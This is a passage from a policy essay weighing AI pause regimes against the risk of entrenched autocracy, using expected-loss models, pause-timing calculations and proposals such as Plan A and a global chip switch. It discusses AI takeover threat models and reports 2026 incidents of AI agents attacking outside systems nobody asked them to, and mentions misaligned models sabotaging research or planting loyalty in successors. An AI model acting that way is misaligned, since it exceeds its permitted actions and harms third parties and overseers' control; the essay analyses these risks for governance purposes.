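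Davidson himself warned that developers would increasingly train AI on automated tasks, which reward success and teach little about kindness. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack, which fits that warning. These incidents don't show that the agents wanted to hurt anyone, but a system's politeness in conversation is a poor guide to what it will do to finish a task.

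Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* object that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to kill everyone. They argue that hardly any competent person wants humanity to go extinct, but many goals an AI might have are incompatible with human survival. One critic illustrates how training can go wrong with a system that was supposed to identify tumours but learned to identify measuring rulers instead.

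Another commenter replies that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, as Hitler needed his inner circle and his soldiers. If he could have replaced anyone on Earth with a machine he preferred, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. Nobody has ever had that much power, so we can't tell from history what someone would do with it. The critic thinks even a tyrant would want other people around to love or fear him, but AI companions might satisfy him just as well.

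Caplan argues in his chapter that only a small fraction of totalitarian brutality was necessary to keep power, and that its main purpose was to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A ruler served by machines would have little reason to remake people in this way, but also less reason to keep them alive.

Davidson's arguments show that a human ruler wouldn't automatically be better than a misaligned AI. They don't show that a human ruler would usually be worse, mainly because the AI that takes over may be nothing like the polite systems of 2025. As another commenter notes, the comparison also depends on how hard alignment is. If it is hard, an AI that takes over will probably have worse goals, which lowers k. If developers nearly succeed, the AI may keep some human values, which raises k.

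### Suffering, liberty and future generations

Schneider-Joseph argues that a permanent tyranny could be worse than no future because it might involve vast suffering and loss of liberty. 80,000 Hours also says stable totalitarianism could be as bad as extinction or worse. Others reply that people who survive under a tyranny have some chance of a better future, while extinction ends that chance. This reply is convincing for most dictatorships, but it is much weaker if Finnveden and colleagues are right that AI could keep a regime in place for millions of years.

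Let k be the loss from lasting autocracy divided by the loss from AI takeover. If AI takeover means extinction and an empty future counts as zero, k can exceed 1 only if the future under autocracy is worse than nothing. That condition is hard to meet, because many people in terrible countries still find their lives worth living. But a misaligned AI might leave people alive or create something else of value, and then k could exceed 1 even if the future under autocracy is better than nothing. For example, if a free future is worth 100, a future under misaligned AI 30 and one under a dictator 20, the losses are 70 for the AI and 80 for the dictator, so k is about 1.14.

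Someone who cares most about preventing suffering will fear a sadistic ruler more than an empty universe. *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?*, a suffering-focused essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, predicts that most civilisations, whether run by humans or AI, would spread suffering through space. If even a free future looks bad, k is no longer useful, because it measures lasting autocracy and loss of control to AI against a future worth having.

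Views about liberty make the most difference when judging comfortable dictatorships. If a good life mainly requires health, friends and pleasure, a rich and mild autocracy might lose only a small part of the future's value. Someone who thinks people must be able to govern themselves and change their society would say that most of the future's value had been lost, even if the subjects said they were happy.

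How much a regime's permanence matters depends on how much weight future generations get. Someone who counts everyone who might ever live will care far more about whether a regime lasts forever than about how it treats people in its first fifty years. Someone who counts only people alive today will care mainly about whether those people are killed or oppressed, and hardly at all about who rules in a thousand years.

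No expert can settle these disagreements for everybody else. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, argues that defining such risk by the value it would destroy ties the field to one group's values. It recommends separating the study of catastrophes from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. A government could follow that advice by asking its experts for the probabilities and debating k in public. Carlsmith doubts that anyone can safely ignore permanent authoritarianism just because extinction is also possible, though he doesn't propose a weight.

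### Obedient superintelligence or today's chips

Arguments about k often fail to distinguish between very different rulers. A leader who commanded obedient superintelligence might defeat foreign rivals, crush resistance at home and leave AI systems to carry out his wishes after his death. 80,000 Hours says that foreign rivals, domestic resistance and the ruler's death have brought down every totalitarian regime that has fallen. The long timescales in *AGI and Lock-in* and Davidson's comparison between two conquerors of the world could both apply to such a leader.

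A leader who controls only the chips and models of 2026 is in a much weaker position, because he still needs human soldiers, has foreign rivals and will eventually die. He could do enormous harm and rule for decades, but strictly speaking he would not be a lasting autocrat. He might, however, stay in power until he gets AI good enough to make him one.

One way to give the two rulers different weights is

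k = p × (loss if the regime is permanent) + (1 − p) × (loss if it ends after a few decades),

where p is the chance that nobody ever reverses the regime and each loss is a multiple of the loss from AI takeover. The table uses invented numbers, with p at 80% for the leader with superintelligence and 5% for the one with today's chips.

| Moral view | Loss if permanent | Loss if it ends after a few decades | k with obedient superintelligence | k with today's chips |
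|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future generations count, and life under the regime is half as good as free life | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Future generations count, and the regime is much worse than extinction | 1.5 | 0.01 | 1.20 | 0.08 |
| Only people alive today count | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

The leader with superintelligence gets more than ten times the weight of the leader with today's chips if future generations count. The ratio falls to about one and a half if only people alive today count, because even a few decades of oppression would take up much of their lives.

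The low figures for today's chips depend on the weaker leader having only a 5% chance of making his rule permanent. If that chance rose to 30%, his weight in the first row would rise from 0.03 to 0.16. A pause law could raise that chance by exempting his own AI projects, or lower it by stopping them along with everyone else's.

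## How alignment difficulty and timelines change the balance

People who agree about k can still reach opposite conclusions about the same pause law if they disagree about how hard alignment is or how soon dangerous systems could arrive. A law with a fixed risk of abuse can be well worth having if alignment is hard but a mistake if it is easy.

### The same law at three levels of difficulty

Let m be the chance of AI takeover and c the chance of lasting autocracy if no takeover happens. If takeover counts as a loss of 1 and lasting autocracy as a loss of k, then

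expected loss = m + (1 − m) × c × k.

The factor (1 − m) reflects that a person can become a lasting autocrat only if AI hasn't already taken over. Nobody knows the true values, so the inputs below are illustrative. Suppose k is 0.5 and a pause regime raises c from 20% to 30%.

| Alignment | m without the regime | m with it | Loss without it | Loss with it | Break-even c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
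| Easy | 5% | 3% | 0.145 | 0.176 | 24% |
| Hard | 50% | 25% | 0.550 | 0.363 | 80% |
| Very hard | 90% | 89% | 0.910 | 0.907 | 36% |

The last column shows the value of c above which the regime does more harm than good. If alignment is easy, the regime removes only 2 percentage points of takeover risk, and a rise in c from 20% to 24% cancels the benefit. If alignment is hard, it removes 25 points, and c would have to reach 80% to cancel the benefit. Someone who believed the hard-case numbers should therefore accept a pause even if it would more likely than not end in lasting autocracy. People who find that absurd probably think k is higher than 0.5.

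Still, large differences in k don't always change the conclusion. With the other numbers unchanged, the regime is worth having in the hard case if k is below 2, and in the easy case only if k is below about 0.2. Two people whose values of k both lie between those figures, a tenfold range, would agree that the regime is worth having in the hard case but not in the easy case. They could disagree about the very hard case, where the regime is worth having only if k is below about 0.77.

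In the very hard case, a short pause achieves almost nothing, because researchers learn so little before it ends. A much longer pause might do more. If decades of work cut m from 90% to 50% while c rose to 60%, the loss would fall to 0.65. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who think today's researchers aren't clever enough to solve alignment, want to use the time to make people more intelligent so that they can. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade. The people most pessimistic about alignment therefore need a pause so long that several leaders would inherit the controls.

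A pause can also fail to lower m. Gan models a country that slows its own companies while a rival keeps racing. Two of the rules he tests are a cap on monthly risk and a requirement that companies do their research with older models. Both make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one, because they slow the leader most near the end of the race, when the systems are very capable and the rival can catch up. A government that adopted such rules could raise both m and c.

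### Rulers need alignment to succeed

So far c has been a single number, but it covers two routes to autocracy that depend on alignment in different ways. In one, a ruler governs through superintelligence, which is possible only if alignment succeeds, at least in the narrow sense that AI does what its controllers intend. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment research, warns that the methods serve bad purposes as well as good ones. It doesn't call for a halt to the research, because badly aligned systems will do more damage as people supervise them less.

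A leader can abuse compute controls even if nobody ever learns how to align a superintelligence, for example by delaying a critic's licence application or switching off an opponent's data centre.

Suppose there is a 25% chance that somebody would use obedient superintelligence to entrench himself, and an independent 10% chance that a leader would entrench himself by abusing the controls. If a pause ends with aligned superintelligence, c is 1 − 0.75 × 0.9, or about 33%. If alignment stays unsolved and the pause holds, c is 10%. k would be lower too, because a ruler without obedient superintelligence would find it harder to make his rule permanent.

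If alignment is hard, this makes the case for a pause somewhat stronger than the table suggests, but only while the pause lasts. The pause is meant to give researchers time to solve alignment, and solving it opens the other route.

Alignment could also succeed only partway, so that developers could control AI that does the work of soldiers and officials but couldn't align superintelligence. Halting AI development between those two levels would prevent an AI takeover, but it would still leave a ruler with AI that could replace the soldiers and officials he would otherwise need.

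### When a pause lowers both risks

The worked cases assume that the regime raises c, but it could lower c if racing ahead would concentrate power anyway. Suppose c is 40% without a regime and 30% with one, and k is still 0.5. The regime then reduces the loss from 0.24 to 0.176 if alignment is easy, and from 0.60 to 0.363 if it is hard. Someone who holds this view of the race could therefore want a pause without being worried about alignment.

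Such a regime would have to bind the state's own projects. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects a moratorium imposed by one government to raise the risk that the military takes over AI work and that a leader uses it to seize more power. He thinks an international ban on all new frontier systems, with effective inspections, might avoid those dangers because it would have no national security exemption. But it would be more likely to become permanent, since AI development could not continue anywhere else. He finds a pause most attractive when a leading company uses up its own lead over competitors, because this needs no new enforcement agency and is less likely to become permanent.

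Even a pause that lowers c can make lasting autocracy more likely overall. In the hard case with the 40% and 30% figures, the total chance of lasting autocracy rises from 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, to 0.75 × 0.3, or 22.5%, because humanity is more likely to survive and keep control of AI, and so to face the risk of autocracy. Opponents of a pause could quote those two totals accurately and still mislead people, since most of the added victims of autocracy would otherwise have died or lost control to AI.

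### How long to wait

Bostrom's main subject is when to launch superintelligence. He counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since everyone now alive will die fairly soon without some medical breakthrough. In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left, and a safe superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400. Building it immediately then raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everybody is below

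1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%.

This doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable, because the calculation compares building now only with never building. It also depends on valuing a 3% chance of 1,400 years of life as highly as the 40 years people already expect.

The calculation changes once waiting can make AI safer. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if someone launches superintelligence today, r the continuous rate at which safety research reduces that risk, h the yearly death rate now (1/40) and h₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best time to wait is

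ln[p × (h + r) ÷ (h − h₁)] ÷ r,

or zero if that comes out negative. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the answer is 9.4 years. The table gives more of the results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
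| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense when the starting risk is high and research reduces it steadily but slowly. A long wait is unnecessary if research is very fast, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait for little reduction in risk.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that research proceeds at a constant pace. He expects a burst of progress once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives, at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months afterwards, and by 25% over the following year. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to pause only once AGI exists. That pause lasts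 about nine months if the risk started at 20%, 1.3 years if it started at 50%, and 2.2 years if it started at 80%.

That is close to the worst time to pause if the concern is concentrated power, because a few people would have exclusive access to a system that could do most human work while they decided when to release it. Bostrom lists coups and a drift towards totalitarianism among the ways a pause could backfire, but his equations include neither and account only for how long and how well people live. He also says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

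In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His criticism fits the paper's go/no-go calculation better than its table of waiting times. By Bostrom's figures, anyone who puts the risk at 50% and expects research to cut it by 10% to 90% a year should wait about two to nine years.

Carlsmith uses a similar model but favours waiting longer, mainly because he gives future generations a lot of weight. He calls leaving them out "a morally glaring omission". For humanity as a whole, the risk of waiting is that something else destroys civilisation first, which he puts at about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. For people alive today, he uses the world's annual death rate, about 60 million out of 8 billion, or 0.75%. Even if a safe superintelligence eliminated both risks,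 another year of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered takeover risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily manage that for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He differs from Bostrom partly because they assume different death rates. Bostrom's assumption that people have 40 years left to live implies a rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times Carlsmith's figure. Carlsmith also warns that the background risk could rise during a pause, for example if existing AI helps more people make biological weapons.

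Both analyses have the same logic as Binder's earlier *a simple model of agi deployment risk* (2021), in which waiting is worthwhile as long as each year raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger percentage than the background risk takes away. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Carlsmith likewise objects to advocates who would pause over a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast it is falling.

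### The yearly risk of capture

Carlsmith's calculation of the expected loss from delay leaves out the risk of concentrated power. If each year of a pause carries some chance that a leader captures the regime and cannot be removed, that chance adds to the expected loss in the same way as the background risk does.

As an illustration, let takeover risk start at 40% and halve every three years, let k be 1, and let the background risk be 0.1% a year. After t years of pause, the chance of a good outcome is

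(1 − capture risk − 0.001)^t × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5^(t ÷ 3)).

| Capture risk per year | Best length of pause | Takeover risk when it ends | Chance of capture by then | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 years | 0.4% | 0% | 98% |
| 1% | 9 years | 5% | 9% | 86% |
| 2% | 7 years | 8% | 13% | 79% |
| 5% | 3 years | 20% | 14% | 68% |
| 10% | 1 year | 32% | 10% | 61% |

Without a pause, the chance of a good outcome is 60%. The first year of a pause reduces takeover risk by about 8 percentage points and the tenth by only about 1, so even a small capture risk outweighs the benefit of the later years. At 5% capture risk, the best plan is to end the pause while the chance of takeover is still 20%, which few supporters of a pause would find easy to accept.

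If lasting autocracy is only half as bad as takeover, the best pause lasts about 12 years at 1% capture risk and six at 5%. A fixed chance of autocracy after the restart would not change the best restart dates in the table, because it would reduce the value of every date by the same proportion.

The risk of capture would probably rise during a pause. In the first year, the agency still has its original staff, and the companies still have the money and public standing to complain. By the eighth year, a leader has had time to replace the agency's director and the judges who hear appeals. If the risk does rise while the safety benefit of each extra year shrinks, the best pause is shorter than it would be if the risk stayed constant at its average.

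The speed of alignment research matters as much as the starting risk. Suppose the annual capture risk is 5% and takeover risk takes ten years to halve. If takeover risk starts at 40%, no pause is worthwhile. If it starts at 80%, the best pause lasts nine years, but by then there would be a 37% chance that somebody had captured the regime, and the chance of a good outcome would have risen only from 20% to 36%. So "alignment is hard" is a reason for a pause if it means that the danger is great, but it can be a reason against one if it means that progress is slow.

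Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a regulator who has to set the rules without knowing this rate. In his scenario, the last and most capable system would pose about 57 times the monthly risk that the regulator's cap allows, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times. A company that put all its compute into safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. It has 30 months to finish development without losing its lead to a rival. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could keep both the risk and the delay within their limits.

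If safety research is productive enough, a company that did only safety work first and then developed the same systems at the normal pace could cut the chance of catastrophe to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. These figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements and Gan's assumptions, and the 75% is very pessimistic. Gan also argues, without relying on these figures, that a pause in which companies stopped safety research too and used all their chips to serve customers would leave people exposed to existing systems for longer without teaching anyone how to make the next ones safe.

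### If dangerous systems are close, or far off

Forecasts of when dangerous AI could arrive range from a few years to several decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for an even chance of human-level AI. When they were asked about full automation of labour, the median differed by more than 69 years. AI has also improved a great deal since the survey. At the short end of the range, the AI Futures Project estimates that once AI can fully automate software engineering, companies going at full speed would need only about 18 months to build AI that beats top experts at almost everything. Under its recommended plan, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

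If dangerous systems arrive before January 2029, President Trump will be in charge of any American pause. People can judge that prospect by his second term, including the sharp fall in congressional oversight. The AI Futures Project's plan would instead run through three more presidential terms. If each term carried a 10% chance of a president who tried to abuse the controls, the chance of at least one would be 27%. Voters would have two opportunities to remove such a president before 2040, which offers some protection unless the president can use the controls to stay in office.

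If advanced AI arrives soon, AI chips are easier for governments to control because a few companies still make and own most of the ones that matter, but that also makes the chips easier for a leader to seize. If it takes ten or fifteen years, enforcement would probably need far more surveillance, but more countries and companies might own enough chips to resist a ruler who tried to cut them off.

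The main drawback of short timelines is that they leave no time to build checks first. Chips that could prove what they computed without exposing anyone's data are still several years away. Courts have no experience with AI licences, and Congress would need to rebuild its oversight. A pause adopted in the next two years would have to rely on inspectors in guarded buildings and whatever independence the existing agencies still have. Racing ahead over the same period would also give a president or company very powerful AI before those checks existed, so c is high either way.

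With long timelines, a government can build the checks before it needs the pause, but it can also impose controls too early. If the risk of capture is 1% a year, a regime that begins three years before a dangerous system would otherwise arrive has about a 3% chance of being captured by then, while one that begins fifteen years before has about a 14% chance. Bostrom adds that people might conclude an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that mattered more. But if algorithms are improving quickly, waiting makes the eventual controls more intrusive, and a regime that starts late may have a higher yearly risk of capture.

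Uncertainty about timelines could make an international agreement easier to reach. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to analyze when a moratorium on superintelligence is in a country's own interest. The case for cooperation is stronger when countries doubt that anyone can build superintelligence, or when the winner would gain less. A government that is sure superintelligence is two years away and will give the winner a decisive advantage has much more reason to race. Such a forecast can therefore make a pause both more urgent and harder to negotiate.

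### Why experts' estimates lead to opposite policies

Experts disagree even more about the danger than about timelines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites the 2023 survey, in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI or coordinate a slowdown. In an interview with Mattila, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger calls extinction "more likely than not" unless governments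 change course.

The table uses four of these estimates as the risk of takeover if there is no pause. It assumes that a regime would halve that risk and raise c from 20% to 30%, and that k is 0.5.

| Estimate of takeover risk | Loss without the regime | Loss with it | Break-even c | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (median of the 2023 survey) | 0.145 | 0.171 | 25% | No regime |
| 16.2% (mean of the same survey) | 0.246 | 0.219 | 36% | Regime |
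| 50% (Irving) | 0.550 | 0.363 | 80% | Regime |
| 70% (Williams) | 0.730 | 0.448 | None | Regime |

This regime is worth adopting if takeover risk is above about 10.5%, which lies between the median and the mean of a single survey. The median researcher surveyed should therefore oppose it, but a government that gave every answer equal weight should use the mean and adopt the regime. At Williams's estimate of the risk, the regime would be worth having even if it made lasting autocracy certain whenever takeover was avoided.

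The estimates aren't strictly comparable. Williams assumes no regulation, Irving gives no date in the remark Klainerman cites, and the surveyed researchers may have assumed that governments would intervene. If so, their 5% estimate is too low for a world without intervention. Some may also have counted a human dictatorship as disempowerment, which would make the estimate too high for AI takeover alone.

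Beliefs about takeover and autocracy also tend to be linked. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down arguments about AI risk, covers eight speakers who argue that AI is a tool without a will of its own, so the danger comes from the people who use it. Someone who thinks this will put m very low. He may also put c high, because a ruler needs tools that reliably obey, and he will see a pause as a way of giving them to the state. Someone who expects AI systems to pursue their own goals will put m high and doubt that a ruler could control them for long. Each has two reasons for his policy, and both come from the same belief about how AI behaves.

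Experts as a group don't clearly rank either worry above the other. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each named the three areas of risk, out of 24, that most worried them for the five years to 2030. Power centralisation appeared on 23.5% of their lists and dangerous capabilities on 21.6%.

The mixed evidence on alignment from 2026 favours a pause of moderate length. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, which showed that a leading company can fail to keep its systems within bounds. This makes a very low m harder to defend, although the agents were far from superintelligent and the failure may have more to do with weak security than with hidden goals. Gan reports that Amodei believes better models have greatly sped up safety work in recent years, but Amodei has a commercial interest in that being true, and nobody has used it to estimate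 how fast the danger falls. If the starting risk is substantial and research is fast, Bostrom's figures put the best wait at a few years, which is short enough to keep the total risk of capture fairly low.

Better tests may not settle the argument soon. In the version of his model that includes safety tests, Bostrom assumes the tests can identify a terrible system but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. With the numbers in the last table, a regime does slightly more harm than good at a 10% risk but is clearly worth having at 20%.

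## Ways to restrain AI that give one leader less power

The calculations above took the risk of capture as given, but that risk depends partly on how lawmakers write the rules. Four questions help to compare possible rules: whether the rule slows dangerous development, who can activate or suspend it, whether it applies to the state's own projects, and whether anyone can end it or appeal against it.

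### Export controls, customer checks and tests without a veto

Schneider-Joseph accepts some export controls, which require chip makers to get a licence to sell their best chips to certain countries or buyers. He also accepts some rules that make cloud companies check who their customers are.

Neither export licences for chips nor records of cloud customers let an official stop an American company from training a model in its own data centre. A president could still use the licences to reward or punish chip makers, who have little chance of challenging a refusal in court. The customer records could also show him which newspapers and campaigns rent compute. It would be safer to leave those records with the cloud companies and require officials to get a warrant for each customer.

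These measures leave most of the takeover risk in place. The agents that attacked outside targets in July belonged to OpenAI, which would pass any customer check and doesn't need an export licence to use chips at home. A company could still gain the kind of lead that worries Kokotajlo.

Mandatory testing goes a little further. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal for CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The institute objects that the requirement would have force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Letting developers release untested models is a serious weakness for safety, but it also means that a president couldn't hold back a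 critic's model by delaying the test. A president could still help an ally by cutting CAISI's budget so that it missed its deadlines.

Governments can also prepare for a pause without starting one. The Institute for Progress recommends using the US dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts an opening phase in which a president makes the first big decisions in a hurry, before anyone has built an expert bureaucracy, and warns that those decisions may be hard to undo. If so, lawmakers should prepare the appeals process along with the inspection equipment, because a president in an emergency will use whatever equipment exists but has little reason to create a court that can overrule him.

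### Pacing American companies

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes four ways for the United States to slow its own AI companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call the ideas tentative and say they spent most of a week on them.

The simplest option is a temporary halt to improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap.

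The next option is to require companies to use minimum shares of their compute for particular purposes. A company might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that the company published nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so they wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research. A company that used that share to improve capabilities would be giving its discoveries to competitors. The government would measure how fast models were improving and adjust the shares.

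Gan's model gives a rough idea of the effect. At full speed, a company in the model puts half its compute into capability research, and its speed is proportional to the square root of that compute. A tenfold cut in that share, from 50% to 5%, would therefore reduce its speed to √0.1, or about a third, of full speed, though the square root is an assumption.

Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could restrict which models companies use to automate AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or make its successor loyal to itself.

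Lifland and colleagues think a cap on risk would be the ideal rule. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the law might require each company to stay below a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Companies would then have a reason to choose safer methods, even ones that needed ten times the compute. But a company just under that cap would still pose a risk of about 11% over a year, and a friendly or hostile assessor could easily move an estimate from 0.8% to 1.2%. Lifland and colleagues concede that this subjectivity makes the cap less robust to government malice and incompetence.

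The minimum shares are cruder than the rule Lifland and colleagues consider ideal, but they have two advantages over it. They would be harder to abuse, because auditors can measure them and the same percentages apply to every company. They also work better when a rival is racing, because they spread the delay out, whereas the risk cap and the older-models rule concentrate it near the end in Gan's model.

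Requiring companies to use a share of their compute for outside customers would still leave gaps. A company with a popular chatbot can easily use 70% of its compute for customers, while a new research company may have none. The law would also have to specify whether a ministry counts as an outside customer. If it does, a president could buy most of a company's serving capacity and the company would still be complying. Since the proposals are aimed at companies, a government laboratory would be exempt unless the law covered it explicitly.

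Lifland and colleagues say the US government could already require pacing with little preparation. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no law lets anyone do this. A president who agreed might ask Congress for a law or stretch an old emergency power that provides for neither auditors nor appeals. This is a reason for Congress to pass a law before an emergency, even if it sets the minimum shares at zero for now.

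### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's larger proposal, Plan A, is an agreement between the United States and China. The project's *AI 2040* recommends it as "the least bad plan we currently know of". In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo lists its principles: prevent sudden leaps from automated AI research, publish the research, let other companies and countries catch up, and make the build-up of compute reversible.

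*Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, proposes that the two countries start by taking joint control of the supply of new chips, locating all existing ones, and putting them in secure data centres that both sides can audit. According to 80,000 Hours, about 99% of the relevant compute is already in large data centres that governments could declare. Under the plan, each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator.

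There would be two kinds of data centre. Inference centres would run approved models for customers. Research centres, where companies train new models, would be on shared campuses with monitors from both governments. *AI 2040 transparency plan* would keep the models and some of the training data sealed, but would open the code, the AI systems' written reasoning and the experiment records to anyone who asked. Members of the public could rent compute there and have the same access as company researchers.

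To stop thieves from copying a model, the campus would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second and publish a copy of everything that left. At that rate, sending out a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored in one byte each, would take nearly 12 days.

If the agreement broke down, each country could destroy the compute that the other had added since signing. Each might hold a remote switch, or the countries might build new data centres where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. 80,000 Hours gives the example of American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. This responds directly to Gan's problem that cheating gets faster as the stock of chips grows, but it can't remove chips that a country has hidden.

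### What Plan A would do to a would-be autocrat

Publishing how companies train their models would make it harder to build in a secret loyalty. If a president told a company to train its AI to obey him in a constitutional crisis, the order might leave traces that Chinese monitors, journalists and judges could find. Publication would also help a judge tell an honest refusal from a political one, because the evidence behind both would be public. *Total research transparency would be nice* supports openness for the simpler reason that people could "learn what's scary and stop doing that".

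Full openness cannot yet rule out hidden loyalties, because nobody can read a vast set of training data and be sure what a model will do in a crisis. *AI 2040 transparency plan* therefore overstates the case when it claims that openness "basically kills" this threat, even in governments, unless the United States and China collude. A president could also give an ordinary model bad instructions after training. When 80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlo whether openness would be enough to stop a president who wanted to be a dictator, he said it wouldn't. He would add payments to citizens from the growth of the AI economy, honest AI advisers for voters and limits on AI persuasion.

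If openness proved politically impossible, Kokotajlo would settle for several independent auditors with access to the underlying records. He thinks this would be much better than nothing. But the public would have to trust that neither companies nor governments had corrupted the auditors, and the auditors couldn't discuss what they saw with outside experts.

*AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a training method is banned if most countries, weighted by their bargaining power, consider it unsafe. Washington and Beijing would have switches that could cripple each other's economies, but no agreed way to argue a dispute before using them. Either government might also use its switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Experts could disagree for weeks about whether a rival was about to build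 superintelligence, whereas radar can show that a missile is in the air. Kokotajlo replies that he would welcome a better structure, but that even this one would be better than the present situation.

The critique also argues that China probably wouldn't sign, because it is perhaps eight months behind the United States in AI and leads in many other industries. *Introducing Plan A* argues instead that an enforced tie benefits the country that is behind. The AI Futures Project's team estimated a 5% to 20% chance of anything like Plan A happening.

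The critique's most important objection is that a government with access to the inference centres could read almost anything, since most economic and political activity would eventually depend on AI. The plan allows some AI use without stored records, but caps fully private use at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, a millionth of the cap on use with stored records. It would also ban new advanced open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines.

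Kokotajlo thinks surveillance would be worse without Plan A, because fewer companies would control AI and the public would see less of what they did. He also says the plan would still work acceptably without the open-weight ban and with much more private use. If he is right, the plan should drop these limits on privacy because their benefits are too small to justify them.

A commenter in the same discussion argues that every plan for spreading power has a similar version in which the governments that run it keep the power, and that they will always prefer that version. This is too pessimistic about the parts of the plan where the two governments check each other, since neither will want the other to cheat on training limits. But the argument is convincing about privacy, because neither government loses anything if the other reads its own citizens' messages. Chinese inspectors would therefore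 have little reason to protect Americans' privacy from the US government.

The scenarios also omit a US government takeover of the AI companies, as a reader of the project's announcement points out. He thinks the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national defence, already authorises one. Plan A's division of power depends on companies staying separate from the state, so the plan would need a legal barrier to a takeover.

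### A switch that stops everyone

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests in *d/acc* giving the world the ability to cut available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. New industrial AI chips would contain a secure component that lets them run only if it receives new signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. Consumer devices would be exempt.

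The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could approve one company's machines and reject another's. A president who wanted to shut down a critic's data centre would have to shut down his allies' and his own ministries' data centres too. There would be no licence applications to delay and no individual decisions to appeal. Any halt would end when all three bodies signed again.

A government could still get around the switch by ordering chips without the component, stockpiling older chips or learning to disable the component. Secure chips of this kind aren't ready, and the states most able to defeat them are the ones it is most important to bind in a pause. If one of those states succeeded, the switch would stop everyone else, and that state's leader would have the exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

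Requiring all three signatures also lets any one body stop the world's AI chips. A country that controlled one body could threaten a shutdown as blackmail. The chips could also stop by accident. If each body independently had a one in 1,000 chance of failing to sign in a given week, the chance of this happening within a year would be 14%. Requiring only two of the three signatures would cut that to about one in 6,400, but then a body that saw real danger couldn't stop the chips alone.

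The switch would also interrupt hospitals and safety researchers, so the three bodies might be afraid to use it even when they should. And the delay would be short, since better algorithms would make up for a 90% cut in about 1.3 years at the newer estimate of algorithmic progress. Coinlive reports that a critic called the idea naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it was daunting, but said that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult.

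### National and multinational projects

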